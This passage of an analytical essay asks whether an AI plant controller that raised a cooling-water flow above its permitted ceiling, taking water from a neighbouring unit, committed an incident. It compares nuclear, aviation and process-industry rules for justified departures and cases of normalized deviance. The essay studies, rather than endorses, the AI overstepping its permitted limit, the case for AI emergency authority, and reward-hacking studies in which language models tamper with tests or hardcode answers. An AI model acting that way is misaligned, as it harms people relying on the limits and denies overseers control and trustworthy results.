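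Badly drawn limits are the most serious problem for this claim. The ceiling of 100 might date from an old pump that the plant has since replaced, in which case the main could now easily supply both units and a flow of 115 did not reduce the neighbour's supply. The engineers may also have set the ceiling too low. And an action within the limits can still fall outside the conditions the engineers studied, such as a flow of 100 on a day when the neighbour's own pump has failed. A departure from the limits is therefore an imperfect sign that the plant has left those conditions.

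Bad limits also produce many records. Suppose the AI writes 300 setpoints a day, the software does not enforce the limits, and 2% of them fall outside a range that is too narrow. That is six departures a day, or about 2,190 a year. If one of those is a flow of 115 that endangers the neighbour, a tired reviewer could easily miss it. An outcome-based register would have left out the other 2,189.

The plant could group its records as grid owners do, who count repeated misoperations of the same equipment from the same cause within 24 hours as one. Under that rule, its 2,190 records would fall to at most 365 if they all had the same cause. Correcting the range would end the departures, but the engineers can do that only if they know the range is wrong. A cluster of harmless departures at the same limit is good evidence that it is. If the plant recorded only departures that caused damage, its engineers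 would have little reason to check the range.

So badly drawn limits are a strong reason not to treat every departure as dangerous, but a much weaker reason not to record it. The record of the AI's departure starts a review, and the reviewer at the reactor may conclude that 100 was too low, in which case the plant should raise the ceiling through management of change. Nuclear plants already have to report some departures that did no harm, though their limits have usually been scrutinized far more than an AI's setpoint range.

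The remaining claim, which depends least on how the event turned out, is that a helpful departure reveals a failed barrier. The command of 115 reached the valve because someone had left an engineering interface open and the flow controller did not check the value. The same route would have accepted 40 or 150. The AI happened to send a useful value, but that does not make the route safe, and the next value could come from a faulty sensor, a bad software update or an intruder.

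Sometimes no barrier existed. The plant may have written the ceiling into a procedure and never built anything to enforce it, just as the project rules for the thin-film machine existed only as policy. The plant then learns that it was relying on the AI to follow a rule the AI may never have received. This is arguably a more useful finding than a broken interlock, because every other rule in the same document may have the same problem.

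A better objection is based on defence in depth, in which engineers install several layers of protection because they expect individual ones to fail. On the grid, a failed relay does not count as a misoperation if the rest of the protection works correctly. The reactor still had its trip at 160 °C. On this view, the open interface was a maintenance fault in a system that remained safe, and calling it an incident exaggerates its seriousness.

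But the grid rule excuses a failed relay only when another relay protects the same equipment from the same fault. The trip at 160 °C protects the reactor, but only the ceiling of 100 protected the neighbour's water. Once the AI exceeded that ceiling, no working layer remained to keep the neighbour's supply at 125. If the flow controller had rejected 115, the comparison with the grid would hold, and the plant could log the attempt as a blocked command.

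A register limited to departures would miss some events a plant should investigate, such as the data-centre transfers in Virginia, which were permitted but caused trouble. NIST's definition avoids this problem because either jeopardy or a violation is enough. A plant could likewise record any event that caused harm, nearly caused harm or went outside what someone had permitted, and score severity separately, as the grid regions do. The command of 115 would then be an incident with a modest severity score, or a lower one if the neighbour had been shut down.

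## How human operators' justified departures are treated

Human operators sometimes break a rule because following it would be more dangerous. Nuclear power, aviation and the process industries have had rules for these departures for decades, and the US nuclear rules are the most detailed. They let a plant depart from its licence in an emergency, but require a report within an hour even if the departure was justified. If a regulator requires a report when a trained person justifiably breaks a rule, a plant has at least as much reason to record an AI's unpermitted command of 115. However, the rules depend on things an AI controller lacks, such as a licence and a supervisor in the room.

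### Departing from a nuclear licence

A US nuclear plant's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes technical specifications, which keep quantities such as pressure within safe bounds and prescribe what to do when safety equipment fails. Until 1983 the regulations allowed no departure from these limits. NRC (1982) proposed to change that, because operators were reluctant to act against their licence and absolute compliance could stop them from protecting the public.

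The proposal cited the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plant had accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push water into the core when the pressure falls. During the accident, the operators needed to isolate the tanks to keep nitrogen out of the core, but the technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need when the NRC licensed the plant. The NRC was also concerned about several failures at once, and about routine tests that could come due during an emergency and distract the crew.

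The resulting rule is section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a licensee may take an action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification if:

- there is an emergency
- the action is reasonable
- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety
- no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent

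Paragraph (y) adds that at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. At a permanently closed plant, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. Later approval would not satisfy this rule, even if the action had worked.

Commissioner Gilinsky's reason for requiring a senior operator was that, as he understood it, ordinary reactor operators had no training in why the technical specifications existed or how much each one mattered. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that the senior operator is only the minimum. If a more senior manager is available, the decision passes to that manager, who needs neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. This is somewhat at odds with Gilinsky's reason, since the manager may know less about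 the technical specifications than the senior operator does.

A review group had recommended after the accident that the most senior NRC official available should also agree to each departure. The NRC rejected this because there would be no time, the official on site might not be qualified to judge, and requiring agreement would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. Instead, the NRC chose to review departures afterwards, and said it would penalize a plant only if the action had been unreasonable given all the circumstances. It accepted that it would sometimes disagree with what a plant had done. Under this test, the outcome of a departure does not by itself determine whether it was reasonable.

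### What a nuclear plant has to report

A plant that uses its emergency authority must telephone the NRC within an hour under the eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. It must also submit a written report within 60 days under the eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*. Both sections also cover events in which nobody used emergency authority, including some in which everything worked.

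| Event | Telephone notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized emergency departure from the technical specifications | 1 hour | 60 days |
| Operation that the technical specifications prohibited | None on this ground alone | 60 days |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications required | 4 hours from its start | 60 days, if completed |
| Trip while the reactor is sustaining a chain reaction | 4 hours | 60 days |
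| Valid start of another listed safety system, such as emergency feedwater | 8 hours in most cases | 60 days |

A plant has to report an authorized departure faster than a violation, probably because the departure happens during an emergency that may still be going on. Such a departure is expected to be obvious when it occurs, according to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, whereas many violations are discovered weeks later.

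The guidelines give the example of a plant that sends a sample from a control-room air filter to a laboratory. The result arrives on day 20 and shows that the filter is below standard. The specifications allowed seven days to fix the filter and, failing that, another six hours to shut the reactor down, so the plant had been operating in a prohibited condition for nearly two weeks. The plant has to report this even though nobody knew about it or had been careless, and even if it replaces the filter immediately.

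A plant must report operation that its specifications prohibit, with three exceptions. It need not report a breach of a purely administrative specification, or a late equipment test if the test, once done, shows that the equipment works. It also need not report an event if a revision to the specification had lifted the prohibition before the plant discovered the event.

The exception for late tests depends on the result, so even this scheme isn't based purely on authorization. The exception for revised limits would be a bad rule for an AI. Suppose engineers raised the flow ceiling from 100 to 120 in May, and in June someone found an April log entry showing a flow of 115. Under the nuclear exception there would be nothing to report, and the chemical plant would lose evidence that its AI had exceeded the limit in force at the time.

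A plant also need not report a safety-system start that was part of a planned test or planned operation. It can leave out an invalid start, such as one caused by a false signal, if the system was properly out of service or had already completed its safety function. The plant must report other invalid starts, but for most of them a telephone call within 60 days is enough.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* describes a valid start of a plant's auxiliary feedwater system, which came on as expected after the main feedwater pumps tripped. The start was reportable even though all the safety equipment worked as designed.

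Reporting rules affect the incentive to exceed a limit. Suppose the chemical plant followed nuclear rules and the ceiling of 100 was in its technical specifications. The plant would report a trip if the AI obeyed the ceiling and the reactor tripped, but it would also have to report prohibited operation if the AI exceeded the ceiling and prevented the trip. Under the process industry's tiered indicators, by contrast, the AI could avoid a recorded trip by exceeding the ceiling.

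The nuclear rules give less support to the claim that operating outside the conditions engineers have analysed is an incident in itself. A plant must report an "unanalyzed condition" only if it significantly degrades safety, and the guidelines exclude minor variations in a single quantity. The NRC's policy is that a plant should report when in doubt. A flow of 115 that took 12% of the neighbouring unit's cooling might or might not qualify as an unanalyzed condition, but it would be reportable anyway as prohibited operation.

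In its written report, the plant has to explain to an outside engineer what happened, what caused each failure or error, and what it will do to prevent a recurrence. It also has to identify other equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job, so backups are considered in assessing how serious the event was. For some component failures, the plant doesn't have to report at all if a backup was working, much as with relays on the grid.

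Most reportable events are "non-emergency events" under Section 50.72, and the NRC says the vast majority of reports do not activate its incident response programme. The agency uses these reports to find problems that may affect other plants and precursors of worse events. The nuclear rules are therefore good evidence that a correct action can belong in a safety record, but weaker evidence for calling it an "incident", a word the rules mostly avoid.

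### The newer reactor rules and the proposed cuts

The NRC has kept this treatment of emergency departures in Part 53, its newer set of rules meant mainly for advanced reactors, while loosening other requirements. The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* repeats the emergency conditions of 50.54(x) almost word for word and still requires a person to approve the departure first. At some plants that person may belong to a new category, the "generally licensed reactor operator". The eCFR's *§ 53.1630 Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* keeps the one-hour notice but omits several others, including the eight-hour notice for valid safety-system starts.

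When the industry asked the NRC to drop immediate notices of non-emergency events at existing plants, the notice for authorized departures was similarly left alone. Sieracki's *50.72 Proposed Rule* lists "No change" for that notice, though NRC staff recommended eliminating six others, including the one for events that could have disabled a safety function. Several companies had told the NRC that immediate notices contain too little information to act on, and that they learn more from the written reports.

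The NRC later merged this work into a wider revision (*Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The details above were in force in July 2026 and may therefore change.

### Pilots and bypasses

Aviation gives its operators more freedom. The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action deviate from the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot doesn't need anyone else's approval, or to find that every permitted option would fail. The pilot must submit a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

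A justified departure can therefore be lawful without an automatic report, and any argument from the nuclear rules has to account for that. But a pilot's departure rarely goes unnoticed. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) tells a pilot who deviates from an air traffic clearance to notify controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance. The controllers need to know because other aircraft share the airspace, just as the neighbouring unit's operators need to know who has taken their water. Some operations also require a report even if the FAA doesn't ask for one. *14 C.F.R. § 133.31 Emergency operations*, which applies to helicopters carrying external loads, requires notice within ten days.

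Requiring the AI to report departures only when asked would work badly. The plant's managers can't ask about a departure they haven't heard of, and they would have no reason to look for one if the temperature peaked at 158 °C and then fell.

The eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same authority to the remote pilot of a small drone, who may be standing safely in a field. The authority therefore doesn't depend on the pilot's own life being at risk. It belongs to the person responsible for the flight, not to the drone's software, although the software may react faster.

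The process industries have their own form of permitted departure, the bypass. A technician who tests or repairs part of a safety instrumented system often has to disable it while the plant is running. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, allows this only if someone with the authority approves the bypass and the plant logs it and limits how long it lasts. The plant also has to put compensating measures in place, such as an operator who watches the temperature and can shut the reactor down by hand. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on the standard's second edition, lists bypassing and compensating measures among the topics that edition changed.

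Bypass logs record departures that are routine, planned and often necessary for safety, since an untested system may not work. Operators make an entry to tell the next shift that a protection is missing and to remind someone to restore it, without accusing anyone. The AI's extra water met none of the conditions for a bypass, because nobody approved it, set a time limit or arranged other cooling for the neighbour. If the shift had changed during those nine minutes, the new crew might not have known that the flow was at 115.

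### Good faith at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island gave the NRC its reason for allowing emergency departures, but the accident also shows the danger of trusting an operator's judgment. After the reactor shut down on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps automatically began replacing the water. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

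The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so within about five minutes they cut back the emergency water. But steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank while the reactor as a whole was running short, and about half of the core melted.

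The operators were trying to protect the plant and acted as their training had led them to, so the accident is a poor example of rule-breaking. Their decision was reasonable given what they believed about the reactor, but those beliefs were wrong. The accident therefore shows why sincere intentions can't determine whether an action was safe.

A similar event had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes, and the core was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers against repeating the mistake. The harmless outcome made the warning easy to put off, and the company had not issued it by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania.

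An AI with a sensible objective could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a faulty sensor in the chemical reactor reads 156 °C when the true temperature is 146 °C. The AI would take the neighbour's water to prevent a trip, though the reactor was not close to one. The log would show the same command and apparent rescue as if a trip had been imminent, and only an investigator who checked the sensor would discover the error.

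### A machine with permission to override

The US Air Force has given a machine narrow emergency authority. Since 2014, its F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

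The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System was designed first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoid the ground. It therefore waits until almost the last moment to act, and the pilot can override it. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system recovered his aircraft from a steep dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

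These benefits are unusually easy to confirm because the flight data show where the aircraft was heading. It would usually have crashed without the system, though a few of the pilots might have recovered by themselves. A count of saves doesn't measure how often the system interferes when it should not, which is why the designers emphasized the first two requirements so heavily.

The pull-up overrides the pilot, but it is not a departure, because the Air Force approved it in advance for those conditions. An authorization-based register would not need to list it. Under rules like the NRC's, it would be reportable, just as an emergency pump starting when it should is reportable. A plant that wants to learn from its AI's rescues should record the authorized ones too, since they show how often the process needs rescuing.

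### Emergency authority for an AI

The AI's command of 115 would not have met the test applied to nuclear operators, and a worse emergency would have changed the result for only some parts of that test.

| Condition | Original event | Trip has failed and the vessel is about to rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Doubtful, since the trip was available | Yes |
| Immediately needed to protect people | No, it mainly protected production | Yes |
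| No adequate permitted action apparent | No, the reactor could trip | Probably, unless cutting the feed would be enough |
| A qualified person approves first | No | No |

Approval seems the hardest condition to apply to an AI, which can act before anyone has read the alarm, but the reactor event unfolded more slowly. The AI raised the water flow at 156 °C, and the temperature rose another 2 °C before it began to fall. If the water always takes that long to work, someone had to raise the flow before the reactor reached 158 °C to keep the peak below the trip at 160 °C. At 1 °C a minute, an operator asked at 156 °C would have had just under two minutes to approve the change. If the AI had asked when the alarm sounded at 150 °C, and the heating had been steady, the operator would have had almost eight minutes.

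In many cases the plant could require the AI to ask early. If nobody answers, the AI stays at 100 and the reactor trips. The person who answers also has to know what the ceiling is for, as Gilinsky argued. An operator who does not know that it protects the neighbour's water will approve 115 every time, so the approval will add little. The NRC's objections to having its own officials decide would also apply to the vendor's remote support team, since the vendor's staff may not know the plant and the plant's managers may start to feel less responsible.

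Software might be better than a person at determining whether a permitted action would be enough. In two minutes, it could simulate hundreds of combinations of flow, feed and temperature within the permitted limits, while a frightened operator might think of three. It could also save the results so that a reviewer could see which alternatives it rejected and why.

However, the software can reject only the alternatives on its list. The best permitted option may be to ask the neighbour's supervisor to reduce load, and the list may not include it. The wording of the nuclear rule is also a problem, because the worse a controller is at searching, the more often no permitted action will be "immediately apparent" to it. Training and the prospect of a review limit this problem for people. For an AI, a plant would have to set a minimum search. Alhazmi's validator, for example, does not provide one,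 since it compares a proposed action only with doing nothing. Recognizing an emergency is also difficult, and in Alhazmi's tests language models sometimes intervened when the ordinary controls would have been enough.

There is a serious case for giving an AI general emergency authority like that in 50.54(x). Engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and the NRC changed its rule because a licence written in advance had forbidden something the operators needed to do. An AI that can never leave its envelope will some day hold the flow at 100 while a vessel ruptures. Engineers can also test an AI on thousands of simulated emergencies before trusting it, which they cannot do with a shift supervisor.

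The argument against such a clause is that it replaces a limit that software can check with a judgment that it can't. The ceiling of 100 would no longer reliably protect the neighbour, because the AI could exceed it whenever it judged the situation to be an emergency. If 20 plants ran the same model, they would share any flaw in how it recognized emergencies, whereas 20 senior operators would make different mistakes. The rules for humans also rely on a person who can lose a licence for acting unreasonably.

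Whether software should act without human approval depends largely on whether the process has a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft diving at the ground has none, and an unconscious pilot cannot approve anything, so it makes sense to let software act first. A chemical reactor with a working trip has a safe state, so refusing the AI permission to exceed 100 costs money but seldom leads to deaths. Part 53 makes a similar distinction for nuclear plants that adjust their output to grid demand. An automated control system may refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation, but only a person may approve an emergency departure from the licence.

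For the reactor, narrow permissions granted in advance look better than general authority or none. Engineers could let the AI set 115 when the neighbouring unit is shut down, after studying that case through management of change. They could also let it cut the feed and use all the water in the main if the temperature passes 160 °C and the safety system has not tripped the reactor. That would cover the emergency in which waiting for approval is most likely to kill someone. In an emergency that nobody has studied, the AI would have to ask a person or let the reactor trip.

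## Whether tolerated harmless departures lead to worse ones

A plant that gives its AI only narrow permissions still has to decide what to do when the AI exceeds them harmlessly. Suppose the managers let the flow of 115 pass without comment, because the temperature fell and the neighbouring unit was fine. The usual objection is that tolerating small departures leads to larger ones, and eventually to a disaster. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

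1. Someone or something departs from a limit, and nobody is hurt.
2. People take the harmless result as evidence that the departure was safe.
3. The limit they actually work to moves, whatever the written one says.
4. The plant loses some of its safety margin, and nobody notices.
5. A later departure happens in the conditions that the margin was there for.

None of these steps has to follow from the one before. But if each of the last four followed half the time, about 6% of harmless departures would end in disaster, a rate no chemical plant could accept.

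### The Challenger launch

The argument comes mainly from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets after the rubber O-rings meant to seal it stiffened in the cold.

Engineers had known about trouble with the O-rings since the late 1970s, as Vaughan explains in Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. They fixed each problem, in one case by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, but new ones appeared. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

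On some flights, hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint but a second one held. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA kept flying without stopping to redesign the joint. It waived the requirements for O-rings, which in effect made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. Vaughan says in the report that people at NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

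In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own rules. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, although she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules under pressure. Engineers had analysed the damage after each flight, and their analysis and the later successful flights convinced them that the next flight would be safe. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her description of the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

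The erosion also did not stand out, because the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, as Vaughan points out in *System Effects*. O-ring erosion looked like a danger signal only after the Challenger accident, and the loss of insulating foam looked like one only after it destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Challenger is a difficult case for defining incidents by authorization. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the first erosion was a departure from specification. Once NASA had signed a waiver, flights with slight erosion were permitted, so a register of unauthorized events would not have listed them.

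Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that people at work are always under pressure to save money and effort. As they try small variations in how they do the job, both pressures push those variations towards the boundary beyond which accidents happen. On this account, people can drift towards that boundary without ever concluding from a harmless result that a departure is safe.

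In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar, described how separate groups had each adapted the rules to suit their own work. These adaptations were harmless while the groups worked apart, but became deadly when each group had to rely on the others having followed the original rules. Snook called this practical drift.

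Snook's account probably fits the reactor best. If the AI exceeds 100 cubic metres an hour often enough, the reactor's crew may get used to having 115, while the neighbouring unit's crew still plans on having 125. Neither crew would see a problem until both units needed the water on the same day.

### How people read a harmless result

Experiments support the claim that people take a harmless result as evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions on a space mission had led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Both groups rated the manager about the same for a near miss as for a success, and much lower for a failure.

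Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants controlled a Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses, and that group tended to choose the riskier option. In another version, students chose the rover's operations day by day, saw estimates of wheel damage on screen, and received payoffs for the results. The researchers distinguish the risk people feel from the statistical risk they calculate. Near misses lowered the felt risk, though people had no good reason to lower the calculated risk.

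Operating a Mars rover on a screen is very different from working in a control room, but there is some evidence from ordinary life. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s on people who escaped flood damage by luck and later let their insurance lapse.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. In experiments published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found this effect when the description of the near miss stressed how close the disaster had come. Logging a nine-minute departure as "trip avoided, no effect on neighbouring unit" may therefore encourage the next one, while logging the same nine minutes as "neighbouring unit lost 12% of its cooling at half load" may discourage it.

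Some reassurance is reasonable, since a run of harmless uses does rule out very high failure rates. But a departure is also evidence about the plant's barriers, and this evidence is alarming. Suppose the managers had thought there was a 5% chance that the AI had an unguarded route to the flow setpoint. With such a route, the AI would exceed its ceiling in 20% of overheating events. Without one, the log would show an excessive flow only 0.1% of the time, because of some fault. Once they see 115 in the log, the chance that an unguarded route exists becomes:

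(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

So the managers should raise their estimate from 5% to about 91%, even though nothing bad happened. People who treat the event as a plain success lower theirs instead.

### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower. They pumped liquid into it for three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in or near trailers beside the unit and injured 180 people.

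The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recovered computer records of 19 start-ups of this tower over five years, ending with the fatal one. Under the procedure, operators were to fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, about two metres. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that in 15 of the 19 start-ups, operators filled it above the transmitter's range, which ended less than three metres from the bottom. In eight, the level stayed out of range for more than an hour. Pressure rose past its alarm setting in 14. Level and pressure both stayed within bounds in only one start-up, and the refinery had investigated none of the earlier 18.

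The operators had a good reason for overfilling the tower. The liquid level swung up and down during start-up, and if it fell too low, the furnace that heated the liquid could be badly damaged. A higher level left room for the swings. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours, compared with slightly more than five for the low-level alarm. These departures helped protect the furnace, but CSB concluded that the operators knew the risks of a low level and not those of a high one.

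Practice at the refinery had clearly departed from the written rules. Managers let operators write "not applicable" beside any step of the procedure and use another method, without the hazard review that refinery policy required. The procedure was also out of date, so operators learned to treat it as loose guidance.

The loss of margin went unnoticed too. Engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the departures, although they had access to the computer records. The operators had no ready way to tell how full the tower was once the level rose above the transmitter's range. On the day of the explosion, the transmitter's reading was also wrong, falling while the tower filled.

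| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

A second high-level alarm, independent of the transmitter, never sounded. Operators had got used to working without the safety margin they most needed in these conditions.

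However, the records don't show departures that got steadily worse. The CSB describes overfilling as common practice across the five years, and a habit of filling a tower slightly too high does not by itself lead to a level of 48 metres. On the day of the accident, the outlet stayed shut, the instruments failed, and the unit's supervisor left for a family emergency with no replacement. The CSB also blames understaffing, poor training and the lack of a policy to prevent fatigue. A crew that had stopped at 50% and then left the outlet shut for three hours would still have overfilled the tower.

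The habit of filling past 50% probably did harm by making the crew used to the high-level alarm. The working alarm sounded at 3:09 that morning, but it had gone off so often in earlier start-ups that the crew didn't take it as a sign of anything unusual. If operators at the refinery had normally stopped at 50%, the alarm would have surprised them, and somebody might have asked where the liquid was going.

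### Hindsight and useful adaptation

Both cases share a weakness as evidence. Vaughan and the CSB studied these organizations because a disaster had happened, and investigators who search the history of a disaster will usually find that people tolerated some departures. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 plants tolerate harmless departures and 400 do not. If 1% of each group has a disaster, investigators will find tolerated departures in the histories of six of the ten disasters, even though tolerance made no difference to the risk.

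Showing that tolerating harmless departures leads to worse ones would require comparing tolerant and strict plants over many years. Neither Vaughan nor the CSB could do that by studying a single organization. But they can show how the process works from the inside, and the mechanism is plausible enough to take seriously without a measured rate.

Most tolerated departures also cause no serious harm. The shuttle flew 135 missions, all with anomalies, and two were lost. The Texas City crews overfilled the tower for years without a disaster. These cases show that tolerance doesn't inevitably end in disaster, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it raises the risk, since two in 135 is a very high loss rate for a vehicle that carries people.

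Researchers in resilience engineering, a school of thought that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others developed in the 2000s, go further and argue that departures keep plants safe. Procedures never cover everything that happens in a plant, they say, so people constantly adjust what they do to fit the conditions. These adjustments nearly always succeed. When one fails, investigators blame it for the accident and overlook the thousands of times the same kind of adjustment prevented one. Trade unions have long exploited the gaps in procedures by having members "work to rule". When workers follow every instruction to the letter, production slows or stops.

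Texas City partly supports them. The written procedure did not account for the swings in level that operators had to manage, so a crew that followed it exactly risked wrecking the furnace. The CSB uses the psychologist James Reason's term "necessary violations" for departures that people must make to get the job done. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a similar problem when their licence forbade a step that the emergency required.

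I would not treat this as a reason for silence, though.

The Texas City operators adapted well to the danger they knew about but badly to a second one they were unaware of, and nobody who understood that second danger learned what they were doing. Someone who believes operators should adapt still has good reason to want each departure recorded, because the record shows where the procedure fails. Resilience engineers would object to a plant that treats every recorded departure as an offence, since operators would then keep adapting but stop reporting it.

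### Reviewed changes and silent tolerance

If a plant studies a flow of 115, confirms that the neighbouring unit can spare the water, and raises the ceiling, it has replaced one justified limit with another, and the neighbour's crew knows about the change. On this view, the plant has not drifted, and drift is a problem only for plants that skip management of change.

The Challenger disaster weakens this reply. NASA reviewed the O-rings repeatedly and in writing, with "every box checked", as Astronomy puts it. But engineers compared the latest erosion with what they had already accepted on earlier flights, so each decision became the baseline for the next.

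The same thing could happen to the flow ceiling. Suppose reviewers approve any increase of up to 5% over the highest flow that has proved harmless. The ceiling could rise from 100 to 105, then about 110, then about 116. After three reviews that each looked careful, the plant would have approved more than the AI took without permission, and nobody would have asked whether the neighbour can manage at full load on what remains. After ten reviews, the ceiling could be about 163.

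A review therefore protects the plant only if the reviewers go back to the original reason for the limit. For the reactor, this means asking what the neighbour needs in the worst conditions, which they can't learn from quiet afternoons, however many there have been. Tolerating departures without any review is still worse, because a reviewer at least has the chance to ask.

### Operators and engineers around an AI

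If the AI's program stays the same and it receives the same readings next year, it will be exactly as likely to write 115 as it is today. But the people around it can still get used to such departures and start to tolerate worse ones.

Operators may stop checking what a control system does. In a 1993 laboratory study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system during a simulated flight task. People whose system was consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. Operators watch a controller least when it has run well for months. Public guidance on language models now gives similar warnings. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* cautions that people may assume the AI has checked something when it has not, but gives no measurements.

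In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. His main argument, quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), is that companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, this usually goes well, and they gradually relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. He thinks organizations mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

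His evidence is mainly a pattern he sees in the industry. The passage gives no count of companies that have dropped their checks, and no comparison with companies that kept them. Willison, who shares the worry, noted that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. Rehberger was therefore describing the early steps of the argument without a disaster at the end, which is consistent with either an early warning or a false alarm. *Conditions, Not Causes* makes a related case, using the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's idea that organizations drift into failure through a series of sensible-looking decisions, but states that the extension to AI agents is an inference.

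Engineers can drift by widening limits to fit what the AI already does. If the log shows the AI exceeding 100 every week without harm, the limit may be too low and raising it may be right, but drift would leave the same entries in the log. The engineers can tell the two apart only by finding out why the limit exists. If it protects the neighbour at full load, harmless departures at half load don't show that raising it is safe.

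An optimizing controller makes this harder because it applies Rasmussen's cost pressure constantly. People under pressure to save steam get tired, forget, or decide that things are good enough, while software that minimizes cost will use whatever range it has whenever this saves money. If the engineers raise the ceiling to 105 to stop the alerts, the AI may soon run at 105, and the plant will have used up its margin on ordinary production.

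### Systems that learn from results

A controller that keeps learning can drift by itself. Suppose the plant retrains its AI by reinforcement learning on the plant's logs and rewards it for avoiding trips. Setting the flow to 115 then gets the same reward as a permitted action that avoids a trip, so the AI becomes more likely to do it again. If the vendor pools training data from 20 plants, the habit could spread to the other 19, where it had never occurred.

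It is less obvious whether the AI would also become more likely to break other limits. Researchers have tested a similar question in language models, mostly by studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the concern that a model that exploits one weakness may learn more generally to pursue whatever it can get an evaluator to reward.

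In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the file that tested their answers. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files so that a wrong answer passed. When the team trained eight models by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The team then started again, first training models on about 15,600 sample answers from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model cheated on over 96% of the puzzles, while another, Llama 3.1-8B, hardly cheated.

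The cheating spread to HumanEval, a standard programming test on which the models had not trained. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for one model and from 4% to 41% for another. The models had mostly learned to override the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code. This suggests they had learned something broader than one trick, although both tasks involved programming.

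EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that after training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

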